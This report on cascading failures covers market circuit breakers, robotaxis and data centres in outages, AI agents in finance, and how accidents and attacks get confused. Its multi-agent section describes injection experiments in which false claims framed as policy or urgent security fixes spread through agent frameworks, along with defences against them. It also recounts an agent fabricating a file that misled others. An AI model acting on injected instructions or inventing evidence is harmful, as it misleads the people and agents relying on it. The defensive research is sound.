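A market circuit breaker stops or restricts trading when prices move too far too quickly. The pause gives people time to check whether a price makes sense, and it lets buy orders accumulate. CME's version paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise have moved the price more than six index points, roughly half a per cent. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. The exchange then found a new price by auction, as it does at the start of each day.

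CME Group (2010) credited this five-second pause with starting the recovery. The exchange was praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its claim, since prices steadied as soon as trading resumed. The pause was too short for people to confer, but long enough for programs to place new orders and for a trader at a screen to notice a bargain.

Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes that the circuit breakers for the whole US stock market did not trip. The lowest threshold was then a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%. Since 2013 the thresholds have been falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500, and 7% falls halted trading on four days in March 2020. A separate rule now keeps each share's price within a band around its recent average and pauses trading in that share for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

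Pauses can do harm when exchanges do not coordinate them. During the crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture and several other shares, but orders moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers and prices kept falling, according to a separate analysis by CME Group. The newer rule for single shares caused nearly 1,300 pauses on 24 August 2015. Many were in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to price a fund while some of its shares were paused. A visible threshold can also make people hurry to sell before trading stops. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they ended trading early on two days.

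### Robotaxis in a San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected up to 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests a confirmation check before it proceeds. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that the requests came in a spike. A backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

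Waymo has not published the number of requests or the waiting times, but a hypothetical example shows how suddenly such a system can fail. If its staff could answer 100 requests a minute, no car would wait long when 90 arrived each minute. At 120, the backlog would grow by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request would wait six minutes behind 600 others. The check is a sensible precaution when one car meets one broken light, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars meet broken lights at once, and they all depend on the same staff.

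Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the company's systems treat each car as independent.

Waymo paused its service, told the cars to park and brought them back to depots in waves. It also began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed with fewer checks. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check when conditions are least familiar. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), wants regulators to demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

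### Virginia's data centres leave the grid

Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line there. The line's controls cut the power within 42 milliseconds and then switched it back on to test whether the fault had cleared. Grid operators do this because most faults, such as a branch touching a wire, are brief. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another dip in voltage, bringing the total to six in 82 seconds.

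Data centres have batteries that take over during a dip, and many also count the dips. A typical rule switches the site to its own generators after three dips within a minute and leaves it on them until someone reconnects it by hand. This rule is also reasonable, since repeated dips may mean a longer failure is coming. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid at that moment.

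In total the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, according to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. NERC found that the data centres had all disconnected themselves rather than being cut off by the utility's equipment. Most of the load did not return for hours. Generation now exceeded demand, so the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level.

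A larger case followed on 22 July 2026, when a connection on another line in the area pulled loose, apparently after poorly tightened bolts had made it overheat. According to the preliminary timeline in Wharton (2026), *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, data centres drawing 2,970 MW left the grid within half a minute of the fault, and another 1,099 MW followed 67 seconds later. The net loss was about 3,800 MW, the largest of its kind that the regional grid operator, PJM, had seen. Frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, and the data centres were back on the grid within 30 minutes.

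The 2024 loss was mostly a common-cause failure, because many sites applied similar rules to the same voltage dips. The 2026 event seems to have included a true cascade. PJM attributes the second wave of disconnections to high voltage caused by the first. That may not be the whole explanation, since the last attempts to reconnect the damaged line also came 10 to 15 seconds before the second wave.

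PJM's operating committee chair argues that the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon's cloud division, replies in a Power Magazine commentary, *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, that no individual setting was wrong. Savalia argues that companies copied the same designs from site to site without coordinating them with the grid's practice of switching lines back on. The two positions lead to much the same remedy, though Savalia also wants data centres to abandon the counting rule. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for such sites by 31 December 2026. These standards will not yet specify how large a dip a data centre must tolerate. PJM expects that requirement in 2027.

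### AI agents in finance

Investigators measured what happened in the Flash Crash and the Virginia disconnections, but evidence on how AI agents would behave together in finance comes almost entirely from simulations and theory.

The clearest experiment comes from Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank bulletin. They had AI investors decide whether to take their money out of a simulated fund. Those using Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by trial and error, all withdrew, even when the fund was sound. An investor who stays sometimes loses everything, and each loss lowers the value the program assigns to staying. Withdrawing always pays a little, so the program stops choosing to stay and never learns that staying has become safe.

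Language models never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund was in middling condition, identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, which made the outcome hard to forecast. Giving each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund made their choices more alike.

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* reports a less comforting result for language models. In the 2026 study, models played depositors who could keep their money in a bank or withdraw it, and they repeatedly made choices that protected each depositor but together caused the bank to fail. This happened with models from several developers and without any instruction to cause trouble. The two experiments used different games, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but a regulator could not yet rely on either to predict a real run.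 Large, fast runs already happen among human depositors, who asked to withdraw more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that more capable models acted more alike in a simulated market. Prices improved when the models' shared reasoning was accurate, but the similarity made the outcome worse when they all received the same false information. Testing each model alone would not reveal this effect.

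In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, give the theory behind this worry. They consider many agents built on one foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt for particular tasks. A fault in that model affects every agent at once. This sets a minimum level of risk to the whole system, like the correlation term that remains however many trading programs there are. Failures can also pass from agent to agent, with a threshold like the one in the branching model. Dividing the agents into separate groups affects how failures spread between them, but the minimum risk changes only if firms prevent the shared fault or stop depending on the same model.

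An attacker could exploit the same dependence. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) models how the compromise of one AI supplier could spread through the banking system.

Officials have started to respond. A report for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025) proposes stronger circuit breakers and changes to the capital and cash that banks must hold. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) suggests stress tests that expose many firms' models to the same extreme signal and measure how similarly they react. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, who chairs the international Financial Stability Board, warned G20 finance ministers that advanced AI threatens financial infrastructure (SiliconANGLE, *Bank of England governor warns of AI-related financial system risks*, 2026).

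Jon Danielsson, an economist who studies financial crises, doubts that most such incidents would threaten the whole system. In teaching slides on AI, Danielsson (2026) argues that a cyberattack on a calm day is a costly nuisance and becomes systemic only if markets are already under severe stress. The Flash Crash fits this view fairly well. It happened on a bad day for markets, but no bank was close to failing and most prices recovered within the hour. The same 20 minutes might have done more damage in the autumn of 2008, when banks were failing.

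## How do errors spread among AI agents?

Trading programs and data centres react to numbers such as prices and voltages. AI agents also exchange statements in ordinary language, and a false statement can look like a true one. When one agent builds on another's mistake, nothing crashes and every message is well formed, so standard monitoring may not detect the error.

### What agents pass to one another

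Agents can affect one another through any channel they share. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists natural-language messages, structured calls between programs, and files that several agents read and write. Agents may also share a memory that persists between tasks, or pass on the results of tools such as a web search. The receiving model gets all of this as text, and nothing in the text itself shows whether an earlier agent looked up a piece of information or invented it.

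The same report describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a name suggesting that the list had been exported. The other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

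An agent can also adopt an error without repeating it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count an agent as having adopted a false statement if its output implies the statement or depends on it. For example, a program that loads data from an outdated address depends on that address even if no later message mentions it, so a search for the original wording would miss the error.

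### Why later agents may not catch a mistake

Suppose five agents work on a document in sequence, and each has a 0.3 chance of correcting an error it inherits. If the corrections are independent, the error survives all five with probability 0.7⁵, or 0.168.

Suppose instead that half of all errors fall in a blind spot that the agents share. No agent ever corrects these, and each corrects the other half with probability 0.6. The first agent still catches 30% of errors, as before. But most of the errors it misses lie in the blind spot, so the second agent catches only about 17% of those that reach it, and later agents catch even smaller shares. An error survives all five agents with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4⁵, or about 0.505. Adding five more agents would reduce the probability of survival to 0.028 if the agents missed errors independently, but would leave it at about 0.5 if they shared the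 blind spot.

Agents that run on the same model are the most likely to share blind spots, but different models share them too. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question had three equally plausible wrong answers, independent mistakes would match only a third of the time.

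Shared errors matter because designers often treat agreement between agents as confirmation. For example, two agents might each be right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions. If they give the same wrong answer in a third of those cases, only 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. But if both are wrong on 15% of questions and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, 11% of the answers they agree on are wrong. Discussion can make this worse. Developers train language models to be agreeable, which can lead agents in a group to adopt the majority's answer, so the fifth vote for an answer may add almost no evidence.

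Often no agent compares the final result with the original request. A reviewing agent may confirm that a program matches its design even when the design was based on a misunderstanding of what the customer wanted. Reid and colleagues also cite an experiment by Barrak with planner, executor and critic agents. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

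### Experiments with planted errors

Xie and colleagues tested six widely used software frameworks for building groups of agents, with three or four agents in each group. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's standing instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. Every agent did in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% did in the sixth, LangChain. Several groups included a reviewer, but it did not reliably stop the spread. The test was close to a worst case, because developers train models to follow their standing instructions.

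How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. Two of the frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, route all communication through a coordinating agent. An error planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached only 10% of agents in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. Motter and Lai's model of network failures shows the same dependence on hubs.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a graph in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the second reads the first's output. In each round, every affected agent that an agent reads has a probability β of passing on the error, and an agent that already holds the error drops it with probability δ. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i holds the error, then in the next round

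sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where the product runs over all agents j that agent i reads. With β = 0.37, the value that fitted groups in which everyone reads everyone, an agent adopts the error with probability 0.37 after reading one affected agent, 0.60 after two and 0.84 after four.

A small error tends to grow if βρ is greater than δ. Here ρ is the graph's spectral radius, a measure of how strongly its connections feed back on themselves. It is 4 for five agents who all read each other, and 2 for a coordinator with four workers. The condition resembles the threshold at r = 1 in the branching model, but it is of little use for one-way chains. A chain has no loops, so ρ is 0 and the condition never holds. Yet in the researchers' chain of five agents, the planted item reached 92% coverage because each agent handed it to the next. The researchers call the criterion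 a heuristic, and they fitted β and δ using a meaningless codeword, which the agents had no factual reason to reject.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how errors spread from measurements of individual agents. They ran each question twice, once with the original material and once with an error added, and had another model score how much each agent's input and output changed. Their method, REPA, estimates how strongly each agent responds to a change and combines these estimates along the workflow. As a simplified example, if three agents in a row pass on 90%, 50% and 80% of the change they receive, 36% of the original change reaches the answer.

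The experiments used three Qwen models, with 9 to 122 billion parameters, in six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. REPA's ranking of the conditions had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking. A regression directly from the initial error to the final output, ignoring the steps between, had a correlation of 0.47.

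REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.23 compared with 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is more useful for comparing workflows than for forecasting damage. In a wider test on ten subject areas, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 but fell as low as 0.50. The scoring model also received information about the planted error, which may have influenced the scores despite an instruction not to treat it as evidence.

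In the same experiments, the loss of accuracy depended on how many agents received the error. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the workflows, when the error reached every agent that read the shared input, and by about 2 to 4 points when it reached only one agent. A false document that all agents read is a shared cause of error, and it can lower accuracy without spreading from agent to agent. The largest Qwen model was the most accurate in every workflow before the errors were added, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when they reached all agents.

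### When groups correct errors

The small loss from single-agent errors suggests that groups keep many mistakes from spreading. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, measured this more directly, using errors the models made themselves. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into individual claims and scored how poorly the claims were supported, from 0 (fully supported) to 1.

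In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Part of this fall probably comes from the choice of models. GPT-5.3's overall average is identical to the first-position average, and LLaMA-3-70B's is identical to the third-position average. Each model therefore evidently kept one position throughout, and LLaMA might have scored well in any position.

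A further test changed the order of the models, which helps to separate the two effects. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, while GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first. Seeing earlier answers seems to have helped, by a little over half as much as the headline result suggests.

The agents corrected 32% of the tracked claims at the first handover and 39% at the second, close to the 0.3 in the five-agent example. Over both handovers, 21% of the tracked claims were errors that persisted and 7% were errors that grew worse. Some of the improvement came from deleting claims, and agents deleted 11% of them. They wrongly changed or removed another 4% that had been true, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. A single model that could consult retrieved documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain.

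These results differ greatly from those of Xie and colleagues, but the two studies tested different kinds of error. Jamshidi and colleagues studied ordinary mistakes on well-documented subjects, where the next model can often produce the right answer itself. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims into messages between agents. Claims that were stated plainly rarely reached the final result, with the main exception of MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where they reached it in 47% of runs. When the same kind of claim was presented as company policy or an urgent security fix, it reached the final result in 77–100% of runs in five frameworks and 32–52% in CrewAI.

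Together, the experiments suggest that groups of agents correct an error fairly well when it starts with one minor agent, carries no special authority and concerns something the other agents know about. They correct it poorly when it comes from the coordinator, reaches every agent at once or looks like an instruction.

### Controls on messages

A control placed between the agents can check what they send. Xie and colleagues built one that splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed and their sources. It lets through claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, it returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence.

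The three settings differ in how they treat claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The fast setting labels these claims unverified and forwards them. The strict setting checks them all against a knowledge base and a second model, and the balanced setting checks only those from influential agents, such as coordinators.

The table shows the share of runs whose final result did not contain the planted error, averaged over three frameworks. The first row shows a simpler defence, in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, and they largely determine the cost.

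| Defence | Plain false claim | Claim presented as policy or a security fix | Tokens per usable, error-free result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 85% | 6% | 12,700 |
| Fast | 97% | 86% | 21,200 |
| Balanced | 98% | 90% | 30,800 |
| Strict | 97% | 93% | 57,600 |

Across all the attacks, the control prevented final spread in 89% of runs at the fast setting and 94% at the strict one. These averages include the plain claims, most of which self-review also stopped. The control was less effective in some cases. In LangGraph, for example, the fast setting stopped only 58% of the claims presented as policy. The attacker made only one attempt and did not adapt to the defence.

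The checks depended on the power to block or return a message. When the researchers removed that power but kept the checks, only 3% of runs ended without the error. The record of claims can also help investigators find the responsible agent afterwards.

Reid and colleagues also recommend simpler measures, such as replacing free text with a form that has fixed fields. In their example, a chatbot asks a booking agent for flights to Sydney but omits the departure city, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. With a form, the empty field would prompt a question. A form cannot catch a wrong city in the right field, so they also recommend checking the final output against the user's original task.

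For shared files, they suggest recording who created each file and on what evidence, which would have exposed Sonnet's empty list. When agents vote, each should answer before seeing the others' answers. They also advise using different models, but the agents in the AI Village came from different companies and the false list spread anyway.

Another option is to give agents better evidence. Yu and colleagues used REPA to choose one agent in each workflow and gave that agent retrieved documents. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than without retrieval, and token use was 16% higher. Giving the documents to every agent used far more tokens. Compared with giving them to one agent, it was clearly more accurate with only one of the three models, and slightly less accurate with the largest.

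### Risks that exist only between agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that groups of agents create risks that developers cannot find or fix by working on each agent alone. It describes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where cooperation is unwanted, for example when they are sellers who should compete.

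AI agents can come into conflict even when each does what its own user wants. For example, two purchasing agents may each serve their own hospital faithfully and still bid up the price of the last available ventilators. Making either agent more obedient to its hospital would not help, because both hospitals want the same machines.

Hammond and colleagues also discuss spreading errors and the correlated failures of similar agents, and argue that errors acceptable in one agent can compound in a network. More reliable agents would still start fewer cascades, because a cascade usually starts with one agent's mistake or one false input. REPA's results also suggest that measurements of individual agents can predict much about the group. But Yu and colleagues took those measurements inside working groups, where each agent received real messages from the others. A developer who tested the same agents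 alone would not learn which ones the others depend on.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing the assembled system with deliberate faults, such as corrupted messages and missing agents. Such tests are expensive because the number of possible states grows very quickly with the number of agents. The same starting point can also lead to different outcomes, so each test must be repeated many times.

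### From the laboratory to separate organisations

Groups of agents designed to work together were still rare in mid-2026 at the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted. The main exception was coding software in which a lead agent gives subtasks to several other agents. Personal assistants sometimes affected each other through shared documents and calendars. Customer-service systems typically handed a case from one agent to another once, with its full context, which left little room for misunderstanding. Most of these systems involve less back-and-forth than the experiments did, so the high rates at which errors spread in the laboratory probably overstate the danger in a typical company.

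The experiments may understate how easily errors spread between agents at different organisations. They used small groups and fixed workflows, and the researchers could read every message. Two companies may attach different meanings to a field called "deadline" or "authorised", and a fixed message format would not reveal the difference. Each company's logs normally cover only its own systems, and neither company can undo a binding transaction alone. A company often does not know which model its partner's agent uses, and the two agents may share blind spots because many firms buy from the same few suppliers.

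A control like the one Xie and colleagues built needs access to the messages between agents. A company can install it for its own agents but cannot access a partner's internal messages. To use it across company boundaries, organisations would have to agree on common message formats, ways to identify agents and shared records, or let a platform operator provide them.

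## Why can an accident look like an attack, and an attack like an accident?

Responders usually see the symptoms of a failure before they know its cause, and they can guess wrong even when the fault is in their own systems. Cloudflare's machines sit between a large share of the world's websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out hostile requests. On 18 November 2025, the company had an outage because its own software rejected a file with too many entries, but its engineers suspected a huge attack on their network. Matthew Prince, the chief executive, described the outage in detail the same day in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*.

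### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a request to a website is to come from a bot (an automated program). A configuration file lists the features, or individual traits of a request, that the model should use. Operators of hostile bots change their methods quickly, so Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

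At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces this file. The database stores its data in underlying tables on several machines, and users normally access that data through one combined table. Before the change, a user who asked for a list of columns saw only those of the combined table. Afterwards, the list also included the columns of the underlying tables. The query that builds the feature file did not limit its results to the combined table, so it returned duplicates and the file doubled in size.

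The software that handles web traffic reserves memory for the features in advance and accepts no more than 200. The model used about 60, so the limit seemed generous. (Prince writes that the rows more than doubled and that the bad file held over 200 features, but does not explain how, since doubling 60 gives only 120.) When the file exceeded the limit, the newer version of the software hit an error it wasn't written to handle and crashed. Visitors to customers' websites saw an error page.

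Customers on the older version saw no errors, but all their traffic received a score of zero. Low scores indicate bots, so websites that block bots would have turned away many real people. These customers could reasonably have suspected a model failure, but the model had received a bad file.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Errors begin (Prince gives both times) |
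| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32–13:05 | Engineers concentrate on Workers KV, a storage service that other products use |
| 13:05 | Workers KV and a login service bypass the failing software, and errors decrease |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and test an old one |
| 14:30 | The old file reaches the whole network and most traffic recovers |
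| 14:40–15:30 | A backlog of logins, made worse by retries, slows the customers' control panel |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Diagnosis took more than two hours and the main repair took another 53 minutes.

### Why the engineers suspected an attack

The network kept failing and recovering because Cloudflare was applying the permission change to the database gradually. Every five minutes, the query ran either on a part that had changed, which produced a bad file, or on one that had not, which produced a good file. Once every part was producing bad files, the network stopped recovering. Prince calls the earlier swings very unusual for an internal error. A bug usually keeps software failing until someone fixes it, so the swings looked more like an attacker starting and stopping a flood of requests. In hindsight, the five-minute rhythm was a clue to a scheduled job.

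Cloudflare's status page, where customers check for outages, also went down. It runs entirely outside the company's network, so an internal fault should not have affected it, but an attacker might well have targeted both the page and the network. Prince calls the page's failure a coincidence and does not give its cause. A rush of worried customers can overload a status page, so the first outage could have led to the second without any attacker.

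A coincidence is less surprising than it seems, because many other oddities would have looked just as suspicious. If 50 unrelated things each have a 1% chance of going wrong during an outage, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

Workers KV also had unusually high traffic and many errors, and web pages loaded slowly, all of which a flood of hostile requests could cause. But Workers KV was failing because it depended on the crashed software, and pages were slow partly because debugging tools were using processor time to record the crashes. The engineers first tried to redirect traffic and limit accounts, which are sensible responses to an overload but could not repair a bad file.

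Recent history made an attack seem even more likely. In the internal chat, Cloudflare staff worried that this was the latest in a series of attacks by Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices that floods its targets with traffic. But Cloudflare faces such attacks all the time and blocks nearly all of them. The relevant base rate was therefore how often attacks bring down the network, which is far lower than how often they occur.

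In Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare contrite after worst outage since 2019*, Martin Greenfield, who runs a monitoring company, argues that automated checks should have validated the file before it went live. Cloudflare has since built a system called Snapstone, which releases configuration files gradually and rolls them back automatically if the network's health declines.

### Weighing clues with Bayes' rule

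Bayes' rule is a formula for how far a piece of evidence should change the probability of each possible cause. It starts from a prior, the probability of the cause before anyone considers the evidence, which is usually a base rate. The next step is to multiply each prior by the chance of seeing the evidence if that cause were the true one. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the new probabilities, called posteriors:

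P(cause | evidence) = P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) ÷ the sum of these products over all causes.

The numbers below are invented, for an outage like Cloudflare's. The odd symptoms are the swings and the dead status page.

| | Accident | Attack | Model failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Chance of the odd symptoms | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.001 |
| **Posterior after the symptoms** | **42%** | **56%** | **2%** |
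| Chance that restoring an old file cures the fault | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.0162 | 0.0012 | 0.0005 |
| **Posterior after the cure** | **91%** | **7%** | **3%** |

The symptoms are 15 times as likely in an attack as in an accident, so they raise the probability of an attack from 8% to 56%. It is therefore correct to suspect an attack at this stage but not to be sure of one, since an accident is still almost as likely. Very few accidents produce these symptoms, but accidents are much more common than attacks.

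Restoring the old file is a much better test. It is 18 times as likely to work after an accident as during an attack, because a flood of hostile requests would continue no matter which file the machines were using. The 5% chance that it works during an attack allows for an attacker who had tampered with the file.

The probabilities after accounting for the symptoms depend heavily on guesses. If the odd symptoms occurred in 5% of accidents instead of 2%, the posterior probability would be 64% for an accident and 34% for an attack. An engineer cannot tell during an outage whether the rate is 2% or 5%, so a conclusion that depends on the difference deserves little confidence. Once the cure is also taken into account, an accident would be the most likely cause with either figure.

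A few industries have real statistics for the priors. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) covers 188 major incidents that European countries reported to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. System failures caused 60% of them, human error 19%, natural phenomena 13% and malicious actions 8%. These shares are close to the invented priors, though the report has no category for model failure.

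Physical attacks, namely arson, cable cutting and cable theft, account for practically all the service time that customers lost to malicious actions. An engineer who suspects hackers should therefore start with a probability well below 8%. But if investigators mistook one attack in five for a fault, the true share of attacks would be 10% rather than the recorded 8%.

### The Illinois water pump

In November 2011, a state intelligence centre in Illinois reported that an intruder using a Russian internet address had broken into the control system of a small water district near Springfield and switched the system on and off until a pump burned out. After someone leaked the report, dozens of news stories called the incident the first known destruction of US infrastructure by a hacker, as Zetter (2011) recounts in *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report*.

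The login from Russia was real. Associated Press (2011) reported that it belonged to Jim Mimlitz, an American contractor who had helped set up the system. In June, while Mimlitz was on a family holiday in Russia, someone from the water district phoned and asked him to check some data. He logged in to check it without mentioning where he was. When the pump failed five months later, a repairman saw the Russian address beside Mimlitz's username in the logs.

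The foreign login came five months before the failure, which made it weaker evidence than a login just before the failure would have been. Anyone who searches months of logs after a failure will probably find something unusual, whatever the cause. The investigators also assumed that a thief had used Mimlitz's password, and did not ask how likely it was that he had travelled. Mimlitz told reporters that one phone call would have settled the matter.

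The federal response team for industrial control systems, ICS-CERT, sent staff to the site to interview employees, inspect the equipment and collect logs. Its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), dated 23 November, states that the team and the FBI found no evidence of an intrusion, stolen credentials or malicious foreign traffic. They had not yet established why the pump failed. Zetter wrote a week later that it had simply burned out, as pumps often do. The evidence against an intrusion was good even though the fault had not been fully explained.

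### The Triton malware

The opposite mistake happened at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. On a Saturday evening in June 2017, a Triconex safety controller shut down part of the plant. The Triconex, made by Schneider Electric, stops a process automatically when it detects danger. According to the energy news service E&E News, everything seemed to be working normally, tests of the controller found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

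A second shutdown in early August led to a wider investigation. Investigators noticed suspicious traffic between the office network and the plant's control network, and at first they could not rule out a malicious insider. They then found malware, later named Triton, that had infected six controllers.

Accounts of the June shutdown conflict. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the August shutdown, says in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) that Schneider mistook the June one for a mechanical failure, which he believes gave the attackers two more months in the network. Schneider replies that its staff were not on site in June, which conflicts with E&E News's account of tests at the plant. Schneider says the plant's owner removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, which found no fault. Disconnecting the power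 had already cleared the processors' memory, so the laboratory could not have found an attack.

The clean result was weak evidence against a mechanical failure. Suppose the prior probability of an attack was 1%, and that the laboratory would find a defect in 70% of controllers that had failed mechanically. A clean result then raises the probability of an attack to only about 3%. But an attack on these controllers could have led to an explosion or a release of toxic gas, so even a 3% chance of an attack would have justified searching the plant's network.

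The engineers also had no precedent, since Triton was the first publicly known malware built to attack this kind of safety system. If a responder gives an unprecedented cause a prior probability of zero, no evidence can raise it under Bayes' rule, because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

In the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022), prosecutors allege that a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute and others designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while it appeared to run normally. Instead, the malware caused a fault that set off both shutdowns. If these allegations are correct, the attackers wanted to stay hidden and did not plan the shutdowns. In June, the engineers were looking at a real malfunction and did not know that malware had caused it.

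### Attacks that imitate faults

Other attackers have imitated faults on purpose. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, changed the machines' speed for short periods and showed operators recordings of normal readings. The security researcher Ralph Langner argued in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the attackers could have destroyed many centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out gradually. Centrifuges break fairly often anyway, so operators could blame the losses on poor manufacturing or bad maintenance.

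Disguising an attack as an accident gives the attacker more time. In June, Petro Rabigh's security team had no reason to change passwords or add a second login step, but it did both once it knew about the intruders. The victim may replace a part while the intruder keeps access to the network, and no government retaliates for what looks like a broken machine.

Bayes' rule explains why an attack can pass for an accident. If the symptoms are equally likely in both cases, seeing them doesn't change the prior probability of an attack. With the invented priors, that probability would stay at 8%, and busy engineers would reasonably look for a broken part first. Imitating an accident is therefore most effective where accidental faults are common.

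An attacker who disguises an attack as an accident must know the equipment well enough to imitate its usual faults, and must keep the damage small, because a dozen identical breakdowns in one night would arouse suspicion. The disguise is also useless for extortion, since victims will not pay unless they know someone is responsible.

Attackers may also study how their victims react. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, the accused programmer returned to the company's network weeks after the second shutdown and looked for records of how the refinery had responded, presumably to make recovery harder next time. An attacker could also learn from such records which symptoms the engineers had dismissed as a fault.

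### When past base rates mislead

Attacks may cause a larger share of outages during a conflict than they do in peaceful years. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, found that conflicts, elections and sanctions again prompted attacks on EU bodies and organisations around them in 2025. Espionage and prepositioning, in which intruders gain access for later use, made up 38% of the activity it recorded. Unused access causes no outages, so outage statistics don't include it. In 2019 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, warned that Russia was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure "during a crisis", as E&E News reported. If that warning was right, outage records from before a crisis are of little use for estimating how likely an attack is during one.

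However, Naydenov and colleagues found that the share of European telecom incidents that were malicious stayed fairly stable from 2012 to 2024, a period that includes almost three years of full-scale war in Ukraine. But the countries they covered were not fighting, and a country at war should expect a larger change in that share.

A change in AI capability can make old base rates misleading too. A 2% prior for model failure might have been reasonable when few AI agents could change live systems. By late 2026 many could, and some had already acted without authorisation. More capable models can also help attackers, which would raise the prior for attacks.

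The next table repeats the invented calculation for a conflict in which attacks are four times as common, and for a year in which model failures are ten times as common. Everything else stays the same.

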